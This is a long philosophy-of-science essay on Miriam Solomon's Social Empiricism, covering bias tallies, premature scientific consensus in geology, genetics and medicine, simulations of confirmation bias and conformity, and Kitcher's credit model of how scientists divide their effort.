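Research on cancer viruses is a case of badly spread effort (pp. 92–95). In 1911 Peyton Rous reported that fluid from a chicken tumour, filtered to remove all the cells, could cause tumours in healthy chickens, which suggested that a virus was responsible. Most cancer researchers paid little attention for decades, and Rous received a Nobel Prize for the discovery only in 1966. Some researchers who found similar effects described them cautiously. When John Bittner found in 1936 that something in mothers' milk could pass on breast cancer in mice, he called it a "milk factor", reportedly because mentioning a virus would have made a grant application look disreputable.

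Solomon finds little ideology in this dispute. Outsiders examining a field look first for the influence of politics and religion, but a field can be free of both and still neglect a good theory because of ordinary professional habits, such as following a respected colleague or avoiding an approach that once failed.

### What happens when the counting changes

The genetics verdict depends on a difference of three points in a short list. One way to test how firm that difference is, though not Solomon's own, is to merge entries that overlap. Her account has three such pairs. Two entries concern the founding of a new discipline, two are ideological, and two concern hostility to outsiders. Merging two entries that favour a theory lowers its total by one, and merging two that count against it raises the total by one.

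| Non-empirical influences | Mendelism | Non-nuclear inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping entries counted separately | +4 | +1 |
| Overlapping entries merged | +2 | +2 |

After three mergers, genetics meets the third condition perfectly, although the history is unchanged. None of the mergers is far-fetched. For example, a university that wants to open the first department in a new subject and a biologist who wants to run it could be counted as two causes or as one opportunity. A defender of Solomon's verdict could reply that ideology about the cell and ideology about human breeding attracted different people. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the two ideological entries apart, but the verdict would then depend on that argument rather than on the total.

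The merged tally shows that counting can't determine whether effort in genetics was well spread. The remaining evidence is that Sager and Sonneborn had results but had trouble getting them considered. This supports Solomon's conclusion fairly well, but a historian could have reached it without a tally.

Solomon herself points out that the result also depends on how the theories are grouped. Her verdict on evolution is favourable because she treats the rival theories separately. If an investigator sorts the same influences into those for Darwin and those against, the verdict is reversed. In a made-up example, natural selection and three rivals have two non-empirical influences each. The four theories are equal when counted separately, but grouping the rivals as "against Darwin" makes the score two for Darwin and six against.

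A good reason to prefer the separate count here is that "against Darwin" is not a theory and has no empirical successes of its own. Cope's fossil horses did nothing to support a belief in sudden jumps. But the same reasoning is a problem for the genetics tally, where "non-nuclear inheritance" combines research on the cytoplasm, on the environment's effects and on the inheritance of acquired characteristics. If each had its own column, some would probably score even lower against Mendelism, and the spread would look worse than Solomon says. An investigator can avoid some of this problem by treating two approaches as one theory only if a success for one would also be a success for the other.

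The period also matters, and Solomon lets the investigator choose any one (pp. 77, 79). As Rolin and Wray point out, the theories' empirical successes change over time, so what counts as a good spread changes too. In 1905 Mendelism had its ratios and some suggestive observations of dividing cells. By 1940 geneticists had mapped many genes and joined Mendelism to natural selection. A single total for half a century hides that growth. It also gives support from eugenics a full point for the whole period, though eugenics had many more respectable supporters in the 1920s than after the Second World War. Shorter periods that begin and end with a major result would be more informative, though each would leave fewer influences to count.

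The result also depends on which countries' researchers are counted. Solomon judges the spread of effort on continental drift across the whole community of geologists. Few geologists in the United States took drift seriously, so a count of American geologists alone would probably show a poor spread. The wider community is the better choice if researchers read one another's work and can build on it, as British students did with Holmes's textbook. It is less suitable for a national funding agency that wants to know whether its own grants have become too concentrated.

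A tally of plus and minus ones works worst when one influence outweighs all the others. Zargar applies Solomon's method to Soviet biology from the 1930s, where the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and his followers defended the inheritance of acquired characteristics against the geneticists. Zargar describes twelve non-empirical influences, including the urgent need for better harvests, Lysenko's success in winning the rulers' trust, a ban on criticism in the press, and foreign scientists' support for genetics. The improper linear model gives each of these the same weight, but moral support from American geneticists did not offset the state's actions against genetics. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, in 1940, and he died in custody in 1943. In 1948 Stalin approved Lysenko's programme, and for about fifteen years Soviet institutions did not teach genetics.

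Several of Zargar's twelve influences are also different effects of one cause, the favour of the state, so overlap is again a problem. It makes sense to leave an influence this strong out of the sum and judge it separately. The model is better suited to disputes such as the one over continental drift, where there were many moderate influences and nobody could force geologists to choose a side.

### Whether a rough tally is still worth making

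Solomon defends the method by arguing that a rough tally is still better than an overall impression. A historian who concludes from wide reading that ideology distorted genetics has also decided which influences to include, which to treat as the same, and how heavily to weigh them. Readers can't see those decisions, whereas with a tally they can see every entry and merge or remove the ones they doubt. The check on the genetics case was possible only because Solomon describes each influence separately.

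Dawes's results only partly support this defence. They concern how to combine facts once someone has chosen which facts to use. Admissions committees had a short, agreed list of test scores and grades, but in Solomon's cases most of the difficulty is in making the list. Dawes could also compare each prediction with what the students later achieved. For how well geologists divided their effort in 1925, the nearest thing to such a score is a historian's judgment of what came of it. Solomon already knew how all four disputes had turned out when she made her counts, so although her verdicts agree with the outcomes, they can't count as successful predictions.

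A tally also depends on finding the non-empirical influences. Rolin and Wray doubt that policy makers can do this, as Robert Klee and Warren Schmaus did before them. Some scientists may even hide such influences, for example their ties to an industry or a religious group. Solomon thinks that the religious belief of the captain of the *Beagle* played a part in Darwin's acceptance of natural selection, but it took historians a great deal of work on an exceptionally well-documented life to find an influence like that. She acknowledges (p. 151) that identifying decision vectors is among the hardest problems her theory faces.

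Rolin and Wray also argue that people who want to support a neglected theory don't need this information. They need only ask whether the theory has some empirical success and whether it has the resources to continue. Those questions are enough to decide whether a theory deserves some money, and answering them is much easier than counting biases. But the answers don't explain why a theory with good results has too few researchers, and the reason affects what would help. A grant might have kept a cancer virus laboratory open, but it would have done less for researchers who feared that using the word "virus" would damage their reputations.

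An investigator who tallies influences should decide in advance which theories, period and community to cover, and how to merge similar influences. The investigator should then count twice, once with similar influences merged and once with them separate. A large imbalance in the same direction in both counts is a reason to look closely at the theory it works against. If the counts give different results, as they do for genetics, the investigator has to look instead at which results the smaller group has produced, who has tried to build on them, and what happened to those people's papers, grants and careers.

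## How to judge whether agreement has come too early

Most of the world's geologists came to accept continental drift during the 1960s. Solomon thinks geology gained both from the long disagreement and from the agreement that ended it. In chapters 6 and 7 of *Social Empiricism* she extends her conditions for good disagreement to agreement. If empirical influences should favour theories in proportion to their successes, then all of those influences should favour a theory that has all the successes, and nobody needs to keep working on a rival.

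Solomon therefore judges a consensus by two requirements. One theory must have all the empirical successes available in its domain (p. 119), and scientists must have come to accept it because of those successes, through empirical decision vectors such as the salience of new data. Peer pressure and other non-empirical influences may speed up agreement, provided they did not decide which theory won. A field that settled on the best theory because a government had banned the others would fail the second requirement.

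### Why superiority is not enough

Larry Laudan and another philosopher of science, Imre Lakatos, required less. Lakatos favoured the research programme that keeps predicting new facts, and Laudan favoured the one that has solved more of the important problems. On either view, a field can reasonably settle on a theory significantly better than its rivals, even if a rival explains a few things that the chosen theory doesn't.

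A made-up case shows what Solomon's stricter rule adds. Theory A explains eight of ten known results and theory B explains the other two. A is clearly ahead, but a scientist who discovered one of B's two results may give it ten times the weight of any other. B then scores 11 and A scores 8, so this scientist stays with B. If A comes to explain the last two results as well, the same scientist scores A at 19 and B at 11. No way of weighting the results can now put B ahead, because everything that counts for B also counts for A. People with very different biases can then all arrive at A without anyone having weighed the evidence impartially.

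If theory A is better than theory B but B still has some successes of its own, A's successes alone will not lead all biased scientists to choose A. If they all choose it anyway, something else has probably influenced them, and the field may stop working on whatever B got right. Under Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it, some scientists could keep working on B after everyone had accepted A. But few will if scientists mostly work on theories they believe, as Solomon thinks.

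### Plate tectonics

Solomon's model of a good consensus is the one on plate tectonics (pp. 102–109 and 120–122). The new evidence arrived in stages, first from the magnetism of volcanic rocks, then from magnetic patterns over the deep-sea ridges, and later from measurements of the plates' movement. Geologists changed their minds in roughly the order the evidence reached their specialties. According to Solomon, specialists in ancient magnetism changed first, followed by oceanographers, seismologists, stratigraphers (who study layers of rock) and finally geologists who worked on the continents.

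Most geologists responded to evidence that was close to them because it was their own data, came from their own specialty, or was presented in a striking picture at a conference. Prominent geologists received invitations to international meetings, nicknamed "roadshows", that presented the case for drift in this way. Some also felt pressure from colleagues or people in authority. Those who held out longest often had results of their own that seemed at first to count against drift. Xavier Le Pichon, for example, argued against seafloor spreading in a 1966 thesis, then two years later published one of the first worldwide accounts of how the plates move.

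No single experiment settled the debate over plate tectonics. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* quotes the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, who credits the key work to more than two dozen scientists, including Tanya Atwater and Marie Tharp. Solomon concludes that the community as a whole selected plate tectonics because it succeeded in every specialty, though no individual chose it for that reason.

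Rolin and Wray find this hard to accept. They ask us to imagine a field in which everyone accepts a hypothesis but nobody could defend the judgment that it is better than its competitors, and they doubt that anyone would call such a field rational. Geology was different, because a seismologist could defend plate tectonics with earthquake data and an oceanographer could defend it with magnetic data, even if neither could survey all of geology. Rolin and Wray similarly describe a ship's crew in which each member is responsible for one part of bringing the ship into harbour.

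The order in which geologists accepted the theory is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, and it can't show that they overrated their own data. A careful stratigrapher might also have waited until the theory explained something in stratigraphy, since that was the evidence they could best check. The order does show that agreement followed the theory's successes from one specialty to the next, as Solomon's second requirement calls for.

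### Two agreements that left something out

In the 1950s geneticists nearly agreed that DNA in the nucleus directs everything else in the cell. Solomon calls this the consensus on the "central dogma" (pp. 109–114 and 122–123), though Francis Crick used that phrase for a narrower claim, that sequence information does not pass from proteins back to DNA. Most biologists thought that classical genetics had triumphed and that the gene had been identified, first as a piece of chromosome and then as a length of DNA. Solomon objects that this identification does not hold in general, and that many facts of heredity make no sense if DNA is a "master molecule". The non-empirical influences were still as lopsided as when Mendelism began, and the agreement prolonged the neglect of inheritance outside the nucleus.

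This consensus was probably a good one by the standard of Lakatos or Laudan. DNA research had far more successes than its rivals and was producing new ones quickly. It also produced the outline of an answer to Lillie's Paradox in 1961, when François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how bacteria switch genes on and off. Solomon could point out that Jacob and Monod worked in Paris, where Mendelism had never taken over as it had in the United States. Still, the case shows that an agreement can fail her standard during one of the most productive periods a science has had. She can fairly claim that the period would have been better still if a few more people had studied the cytoplasm.

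Solomon judges physicists' agreement on the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, reached around 1930, less harshly (pp. 127–129). On this interpretation nothing determines exactly what a particle will do, and physics can give only probabilities. Causal interpretations were also possible, but they let distant events affect each other directly. Solomon follows the philosopher James Cushing, who argued that Copenhagen won by historical accident. Its supporters held positions of authority, the intellectual mood in Germany between the wars suited it, and Louis de Broglie had made a needlessly weak attempt at a causal theory. When David Bohm produced a better one, physicists dismissed it for reasons that included religion, metaphysics and dislike of communism, since communists favoured causal theories.

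Nearly all the influences on physicists favored the Copenhagen interpretation, yet Solomon thinks physics may have lost nothing when they agreed on it. Physicists gave up no empirical successes by dropping causal interpretations, which predicted nothing that Copenhagen didn't, so she calls quantum mechanics lucky.

It may have been less lucky than that. Bohm's theory led John Bell to ask whether the direct influence between distant events could be avoided, and in 1964 he proved that no theory without it could match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Physicists have been testing this in experiments since the 1970s. Bohm's approach had no successes of its own, but it led to an important result, which might have come sooner if more people had worked on the approach. Solomon's standard counts the successes that theories already have, so it can miss this kind of loss.

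### An operation adopted before the evidence

A plainer case of premature agreement comes from medicine (pp. 124–126). From 1967 surgeons tried to prevent strokes by joining an artery in the scalp to one on the surface of the brain, so blood could flow around a blockage. The reasoning was simple and attractive, and the operation spread before anyone had compared patients who had it with similar patients who did not. Solomon counts about four non-empirical influences that favoured the operation and one that opposed it.

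In 1985 an international trial reported on 1,377 patients randomly assigned to medical treatment alone or medical treatment plus surgery. Strokes came sooner and more often in the surgical group, even though 96% of the new connections stayed open. Surgeons had seen that the operation did what they intended to the artery, which was easy to mistake for success in preventing strokes.

Most surgeons stopped using the operation for this purpose. Some objected that participating hospitals had operated on many suitable patients outside the trial, so those in it might not have been typical. A second trial, published in 2011, included only patients whose brain scans showed poor blood flow, who had the most to gain. The researchers stopped recruiting early because a benefit was so unlikely. After two years, 21% of the surgical patients and 23% of the others had suffered one of the strokes or deaths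 that the trial counted. This result supports the surgeons' change of mind in 1985.

Solomon's verdict is surely right here, but reaching it doesn't require her strict standard. The operation had not been shown to prevent strokes, so Laudan would have objected to it too. Cases like genetics do test her standard, since the winning theory had a great deal of evidence and a rival had a little of its own.

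### When an agreement should break up

If a consensus is appropriate only while one theory has all the successes, it should end when a rival gains a success that the accepted theory lacks. Some researchers should then move to the rival, and the conditions for good disagreement apply again.

Solomon's example of a consensus that lasted too long is doctors' view that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers (pp. 132–134). Drugs that reduced acid did heal ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, working in Perth, Australia, found a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in the stomachs of most ulcer patients they examined, and proposed that it was the cause. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994.

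The ten-year delay was partly the time it took to get good evidence. Finding a bacterium beside an ulcer doesn't show that it caused the ulcer. In one of the most convincing trials, published in 1993, ulcers returned within a year in 8% of patients who had taken antibiotics and 86% of those who had not. Other laboratories had begun to study the bacterium within a couple of years of the first reports. The charge of slowness therefore applies more to how doctors prescribed than to how research was distributed, and Solomon's standard is mainly about research.

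The ulcer case also shows that the verdict depends on the choice of domain. Aspirin and similar painkillers cause many ulcers in people who have no infection, so the bacterial theory has never had all the successes if the domain is all peptic ulcers. It comes much closer if the domain is ulcers in infected patients. Almost any theory can meet the standard if the domain is narrow enough, so anyone who applies the standard should choose the domain before listing the successes.

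In the case of cold fusion, Solomon thinks a consensus broke up when it should have held (pp. 129–132). Physicists had agreed that atomic nuclei do not fuse at a noticeable rate at room temperature. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced fusion in a simple electrical cell, and for some months scientists were divided. Solomon counts five non-empirical influences on each side, so the biases were evenly balanced. But cold fusion had no robust success, since other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the reported heat. On her view, an even spread of biases cannot justify work on a theory without such success.

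That is a sound verdict on the researchers who carried on for years, but it is too harsh on those who spent April 1989 trying to repeat the experiment, since they were finding out whether the theory had a success. In *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, Boaz Miller compares Fleischmann and Pons, whose colleagues punished them for going public without enough evidence, with Arthur Eddington, Robert Millikan and Louis Pasteur. These three arguably did the same, but their claims turned out to be true and they received praise. A rule for breaking up a consensus therefore has to allow a short period of checking, in which scientists give a theory some attention because of a reported success that no one can yet confirm.

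### Oreskes's objections

Oreskes, the historian quoted earlier on plate tectonics, is also Solomon's strongest critic on the subject. In *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008), she argues that perhaps no theory in the history of science has met the standard for consensus, and that plate tectonics didn't either. The theory had many successes in the 1960s but left some things unexplained, including features of the earth's internal structure and strength and some old, persistent features of the continents.

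Solomon replied in the same issue of *Perspectives on Science*. According to Sloane Wesloh's class presentation on *The Devil is in the (historical) details*, the core of her reply is that science should aim at empirical success, and consensus is not a goal in itself. If so, a standard for consensus can be sound even if fields rarely meet it, and its rarely being met means that some people should nearly always be working on something else.

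The reply is consistent with the rest of Solomon's theory, but it doesn't solve the problem with her example. If plate tectonics failed the standard, then the good consensus and the bad one in chapter 6 both failed it, and geology and genetics differ only in degree. Wesloh suggests that Oreskes may have held Solomon to too strict a wording, since in 1994 Solomon had asked only that the chosen theory have "greater empirical success". But Oreskes's reading matches the 2001 book, where Solomon permits consensus "only in the extreme case that one theory has all the empirical successes".

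A better defence relies on the word "available". A fact that one theory leaves unexplained counts as a success for a rival only if the rival explains it. On this reading, plate tectonics had to account for everything that any competing theory could account for, which is much less than everything about the earth. Solomon's treatment of quantum mechanics supports this reading, because her test there was whether physicists had lost any success by agreeing.

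Oreskes's objection then depends on whether a rival theory did explain the leftover facts. The Soviet geologist Vladimir Beloussov, who never accepted plate tectonics, thought that vertical movements explained the interiors of continents better than drifting plates could. If he was right about even a few of those regions, the consensus came slightly too early by Solomon's standard, and a handful of geologists should have stayed with his approach. That seems a sensible result, because it would not have required anyone to doubt that the Atlantic is widening.

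Oreskes also objects on political grounds. Solomon wants funding agencies to support dissenters, whom she regards as marginal and short of resources. Oreskes answers that in recent decades people have used dissent as a political tool against the evidence that smoking causes cancer and that human activity is warming the climate. Some of those dissenters were very well funded. According to Wesloh's summary, Solomon replies that she favours only scientifically productive dissent, which develops successes that other theories don't have.

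Solomon's test handles dissenters whose rival theory explains nothing. It works less well against the tobacco industry's methods. The companies also paid for respectable research into other causes of cancer, such as heredity, and some of it produced real results. That work would pass the test, although its sponsors valued it for drawing attention away from cigarettes. Wesloh also asks how anyone can recognise productive dissent except in hindsight.

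A consensus can inform decisions about both policy and research funding. A government deciding whether to tax cigarettes needs to know whether to believe that smoking causes cancer, while a research council needs to know whether it should still pay anyone to look for other explanations. Solomon's standard is meant for the research council. It gives the government no reason to wait, since a theory can be supported well enough to act on long before it accounts for all of its rivals' successes.

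Miller offers a test that suits the government better. A consensus probably rests on knowledge if the researchers mean the same things by their terms, if several different kinds of evidence appear to support the same conclusion, and if the people who accept it are socially diverse. Oreskes proposed similar checks in 2019 and also asked whether dissenters have had a proper hearing. An outsider can apply these tests without a list of every theory's successes. Miller also insists that a few stubborn dissenters do not show that the majority lacks knowledge.

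### Fields with few agreed successes

Solomon's standard is demanding in a mature science but can be easy to meet in a new field. Suppose one theory of a new disease has correctly predicted a single outbreak, and three other theories are too recent to have predicted anything. The first theory has all the successes so far, so the whole field could adopt it under Solomon's standard. The standard is most permissive when the least is known, which is when, by Kitcher's arithmetic, it would often be better to keep several approaches going.

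The remedy is to give rival theories a fair trial before agreeing on one. The leading theory should also have enough empirical successes that one more result would be unlikely to change the comparison. Solomon does not explicitly state either requirement, but without them a theory could win simply by starting early.

Scientists can also disagree about what counts as a success, so polling only one group can make a hypothesis look settled when another group rejects it. Miller describes how nineteenth-century crystallographers accepted Amedeo Avogadro's hypothesis that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, while nearly all organic chemists rejected it. The hypothesis worked well for the crystallographers, but it gave the chemists wrong quantities for many compounds. The two groups could agree only after chemists had clearly distinguished atoms from molecules and realised that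 a molecule of an element can contain more than one atom.

AI alignment researchers disagree in this way about how much today's tests prove, so each group could claim that its own agenda has all the successes that matter. Agreement within one group is therefore poor evidence that the field should converge, and if the whole field agreed, we would need to look closely at what caused it. Judging by the geologists' history, if people in different specialties changed their minds at different times, each after a result they had the skill to check, the results probably persuaded them. If they all changed their minds in the same year, after a change in funding or the arrival of a fashionable employer, the agreement has probably come too early.

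## Whether biases balance out without anyone arranging it

Solomon rejects the hope that scientists' biases will balance out across a community without anyone arranging it, writing that "there is no invisible hand of reason". Adam Smith had written that people who pursue their own gain often serve the public without meaning to, as if an invisible hand led them. In science, something similar would happen if pride tied one chemist to the old theory and another to the new one, or if French and British loyalties pulled in opposite directions, and these biases cancelled out.

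Solomon's evidence is the lopsided tally for genetics, but a single case does not show that lopsided cases are common. *Social Empiricism* also argues more generally that the non-empirical influences in any one dispute are too few, and too likely to be linked, for chance to even them out.

### Too few influences

Suppose two theories compete, and each non-empirical influence is equally likely to favour either one, whatever the others do. Counting the influences is then like counting heads in a series of coin tosses. With n influences, the chance that at least 80% of them favour the same theory is

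P = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ,

where m is n/5 rounded down and C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k influences out of n. With five influences there are 32 possible outcomes, and 12 of them are splits of 4 to 1 or 5 to 0.

| Independent influences | Chance of a split of 80 to 20 or worse |
|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 10.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 50 | about 1 in 42,000 |

If all of Solomon's 50 to 100 types of influence acted independently in every dispute, chance would balance them rather well. But her cases involve far fewer, such as ten for cold fusion and about five for the artery operation, where the influences split four to one. With five influences, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in more than a third of disputes.

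A split of four to one gives an investigator little reason to suspect a conspiracy or a deep prejudice, since coin tosses would often produce the same split. This doesn't weaken Solomon's argument, because an uneven balance of biases can distort a field whether or not it has a systematic cause.

Her third condition requires an equal split, which is stricter than avoiding a split of 80 to 20. Adding influences makes both gross imbalance and perfect equality less likely. The probability of an exact tie is 24.6% with ten influences and 17.6% with twenty. Anyone who trusts the invisible hand therefore has to say how rough a balance is good enough. With a lenient standard and twenty independent influences, they would have a reasonable case.

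### Shared causes

The influences on real scientists are seldom independent. A charismatic teacher may give students a taste for a certain kind of theory, loyalty to the department, a low opinion of a rival school and a political outlook. An investigator would count four influences, but they all favor the same theory because they come from one teacher. If twenty influences come in five such sets of four, they balance no better than five coin tosses, and the chance of a split of 80 to 20 or worse is 37.5%, compared with 1.2% for twenty independent influences.

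A single shared cause can upset the balance as much. Suppose that ten of the twenty influences come from one teacher and always favour the same theory, while the other ten are independent. The split reaches 80 to 20 if six or more of the independent influences also favour that theory, which has a probability of 37.7%.

Weaker links matter as well. Score each influence +1 if it favours the first theory and −1 if it favours the second, and suppose that the scores of any two influences have a correlation of ρ. The average of n scores then varies as much as the average of only

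n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, twenty influences are worth about four independent ones and a hundred are worth fewer than five. No number of them, however large, is worth more than five.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect links of some strength. Several influences on Solomon's list tend to favour whichever theory is already established. Conservativeness does so by definition. Deference to authority usually does too, because the authorities made their names with that theory, and so does peer pressure, because most peers accept it. Radicalism works against the established theory, and competitiveness sometimes does, but it would be a coincidence if these opposing influences were equally strong.

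### Stubborn scientists

Biases can also affect how long a disagreement lasts. Philosophers have studied this with computer simulations that represent a scientist's behaviour with a few simple rules. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published an influential one in 2010.

Zollman's motivating case was the peptic ulcer. Some doctors had suspected bacteria long before Warren and Marshall found them. But in 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria were living there. He had used a stain that shows *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. His study looked like strong evidence, so it was sensible for each researcher to find it convincing, and most gave up on bacteria for about twenty years.

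In the simulation, a small group of scientists choose between two methods, one of which succeeds more often, though they don't know which. In every round, each scientist picks the method that looks better to her and applies it 1,000 times. She then revises her beliefs by the standard rules of probability, using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. An unlucky run of results can persuade everyone to drop the better method, and they may never learn of their mistake, because a method that nobody uses produces no data.

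Zollman ran the simulation for 10,000 rounds. Groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours found the better method more often than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, because a misleading result did not reach the whole group at once. He then made the scientists stubborn by giving them starting beliefs as firm as if they had already seen thousands of trials. When the scientists were very stubborn, the fully connected groups did best, because their members kept testing their own favourite methods for long enough and eventually all agreed on the basis of the shared data. Stubborn scientists with only two neighbours saw too little evidence to change their minds, and many of those groups had still not agreed when the simulation ended.

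Stubbornness and sparse communication therefore each preserve useful disagreement, but together they preserve it for too long. Zollman said the groups needed "transient diversity". Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many other aids to group problem-solving work the same way. Their examples include reluctance to change course and errors in passing on information, neither of which requires anyone to want credit.

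Experiments with people give mixed support to the claim about communication. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd had groups combine ingredients into a remedy in a computer game, and partly connected groups produced more complex remedies than fully connected ones. But in 2012 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups search a hidden map for oil, and the more connected groups did better, even though the map had features thought to favour sparse connections. People changed how much they explored depending on whom they could see, which Zollman's simulated scientists cannot do.

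### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and trust evidence that fits what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, the philosophers Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) present a version of a model they first published in 2024. This version closely follows Zollman's model, except that scientists may reject their colleagues' results. One method succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%.

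A scientist in this model uses her own beliefs to calculate how probable a colleague's results were. If that probability is λ, she accepts the results with probability λᵗ, where t is the strength of her bias. When t is 0, she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the results 56% of the time when t is 0.25 and 32% of the time when t is 0.5. She always accepts her own data.

Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. As the bias grew stronger, up to a t of 0.75, more groups ended up agreeing on the better method. Scientists who preferred that method needed more poor results before they would abandon it, so someone was usually still testing it when its results improved. But agreement could take longer with bias. Without it, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds, while at the strongest setting a few per cent of groups had not agreed after 30,000.

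Their 2024 paper also modeled a harsher bias, in which scientists discard any result that seems less probable than a fixed threshold. Groups then often split into permanent camps, because data from one camp no longer affected the other. When the threshold was strict, fewer scientists ended up with the right belief. Members whom no result could persuade apparently harm a field, though it can tolerate members who are merely hard to persuade.

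The benefit is also limited to hard problems. It mostly disappears when the group is large, the experiments are big or the two methods differ more clearly, because unbiased groups then nearly always succeed. Gabriel and O'Connor chose a gap of 0.1 percentage points to make a choice between two options as difficult as the problems scientists struggle with. Such a small gap is a fair way to represent geology in 1930, when the evidence on continental drift was hard to interpret, but a poor way to represent the artery operation, where one large trial changed most surgeons' minds.

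The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that values which push scientists towards a predetermined conclusion can make a group more reliable even while they harm the individual's thinking. Zollman describes another model in which biased communities outperform unbiased ones, but warns that small changes in such a community's social structure can take its performance from excellent to abysmal.

The mix of opinions in these simulations depends on the programmer, who chose each scientist's starting opinion separately and at random. The results therefore don't bring the invisible hand back, even though the simulated scientists do not intend their biases to help anyone. If each of six scientists is equally likely to start on either side, the chance that all six start on the same side is only about 3%. But if one teacher had trained all six, they might all begin with the worse method. Confirmation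 bias would then have no disagreement to preserve, and nobody would collect data on the better method.

The programmer also chose how biased the scientists were. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have suggested that confirmation bias may have evolved because it helps groups reason, since people who defend opposing positions give the group better arguments to judge. That might explain why the bias is common. But it would have evolved to suit small groups arguing face to face, and there is no reason to expect the same amount of bias to suit a worldwide profession that communicates through journals.

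Markets tend to correct shortages because a shortage raises the price, which attracts sellers. Most biases have no comparable mechanism. When continental drift has too few supporters, the credit a geologist could win by working on it might increase, but her fondness for her own fossils does not.

### Pressure to agree

Simulations of conformity give much less encouraging results. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2020), James Weatherall and O'Connor simulated scientists who weigh their beliefs about which method works better against a preference for doing what their neighbours do. A scientist may believe in the better method but use the worse one to fit in, so she produces no data that could persuade others. Conformity generally made groups less likely to agree on the right answer. In some networks, closely knit clusters settled on opposite methods and kept using them.

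In *Truth and Conformity on Networks* (2021), Aydin Mohseni and Cole Williams simulated people who receive private evidence, state opinions in public, and want both to be right and to fit in. Others hear the opinions but do not see the evidence. An opinion stated partly to fit in is a poor guide to what the speaker has seen, so a large majority may rest on very little data. The simulated people learned the truth most reliably in networks with fewer connections and no dominant centre, where a variety of opinions survived and it was easier to be honest.

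Confirmation bias and conformity both make scientists less responsive to evidence, but they have opposite effects on a divided group. Confirmation bias holds each scientist to her earlier opinion, whereas conformity moves her towards other people's.

### Influences that separate scientists and influences that gather them

The same contrast applies to the other influences on Solomon's list. Scientists diverge when an influence draws each of them towards something of her own, such as her data or her teacher's views, and converge when it draws them towards something they share.

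| Influence | Usual effect | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to one's own data | Separates | Most of the field works on the same data |
| Training | Separates | One department trains most of the field |
| Pride | Separates | Nearly everyone has defended the same theory in public |
| Salience | Separates | One striking result reaches everyone at once |
| Deference to authority | Gathers | Rival authorities have their own followers |
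| Peer pressure | Gathers | Scientists answer to separate groups of peers |
| Conservativeness | Gathers | Different places have different established theories |

This grouping cuts across Solomon's two classes. Attachment to one's own data is empirical and pride is not, yet both usually keep a disagreement going. Pride does so only after scientists have taken sides, so it can't start a disagreement.

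Solomon's tally doesn't distinguish biases that separate scientists from biases that gather them. Suppose pride is the only non-empirical influence on one side of a dispute and peer pressure is the only one on the other. Each counts as one point, so her third condition is satisfied. But pride only keeps a theory's existing supporters, while peer pressure also wins over newcomers and gets stronger as the majority grows. The tally could therefore be even while one theory was running out of younger supporters.

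Peer pressure can add to a field's diversity only when it acts within separate groups. Imagine 100 geologists, 30 in a southern school and 70 in a northern one. Because of the local fossils, 18 southerners but only 7 northerners favour continental drift, which gives it 25 supporters. If every geologist gives in to the majority of the whole profession, drift will have none. If each gives in to the majority of her own school, all 30 southerners will support drift and all 70 northerners will oppose it, so its support will rise from 25 to 30.

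The gain depends on the schools already leaning in different directions. If only 14 of the 30 southerners had favoured drift at the start, pressure within the schools would have eliminated its supporters as completely as pressure across the profession. Something else, such as the fossils or a respected local teacher like du Toit, has to create the initial difference.

The schools must also stay in contact, or they may end up permanently divided, like the clusters in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. Geologists avoided this partly because they kept reading work from other countries, and people from many schools then saw the same new evidence at the conferences of the 1960s.

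Anyone examining a field should therefore find out whose approval its researchers depend on. Peer pressure will act on ten laboratories in ten cities as it would on a single school if the same few people review their grants, referee their papers and hire their students.

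## How the credit explanation works, and Solomon's case against it

A scientist's chance of getting credit for work on a theory falls as more colleagues join, because any of them might get the recognition instead, but most biases are equally strong however many people work on the theory. Kitcher based the credit explanation on this difference in his 1990 paper and developed it in chapter 8 of *The Advancement of Science* (1993).

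### Credit as a lottery

In the 1990 paper, Kitcher imagines a second country whose chemists are complete egoists. They work on the important molecule only because whoever finds its structure will win a coveted prize. As before, a method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it. Kitcher also assumes that if a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win the prize.

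Choosing a method is then like buying a ticket in a lottery that may not pay out at all. If n of the N chemists use method 1, each of them has a chance of p₁(n)/n of winning the prize. One of them would do better to switch to method 2 if

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n,

where the extra 1 is the chemist herself, since she would be joining the people already there. The community settles once nobody on either method can gain by switching.

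Kitcher took the idea partly from the biologist R. A. Fisher, who explained why many species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, each one fathers more offspring on average, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren. Males then become more common until the advantage disappears. In Kitcher's model, a method with few users attracts chemists in the same way.

In the earlier example of 100 chemists, where crystallography had a ceiling of 0.5 and models had 0.4, credit seekers would settle with 57 on crystallography and 43 on models. Although none of them is trying to help chemistry, their chance of finding the structure is 82.4%, close to the 82.7% they would have at the best split of 52 to 48.

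### Ten researchers and two theories

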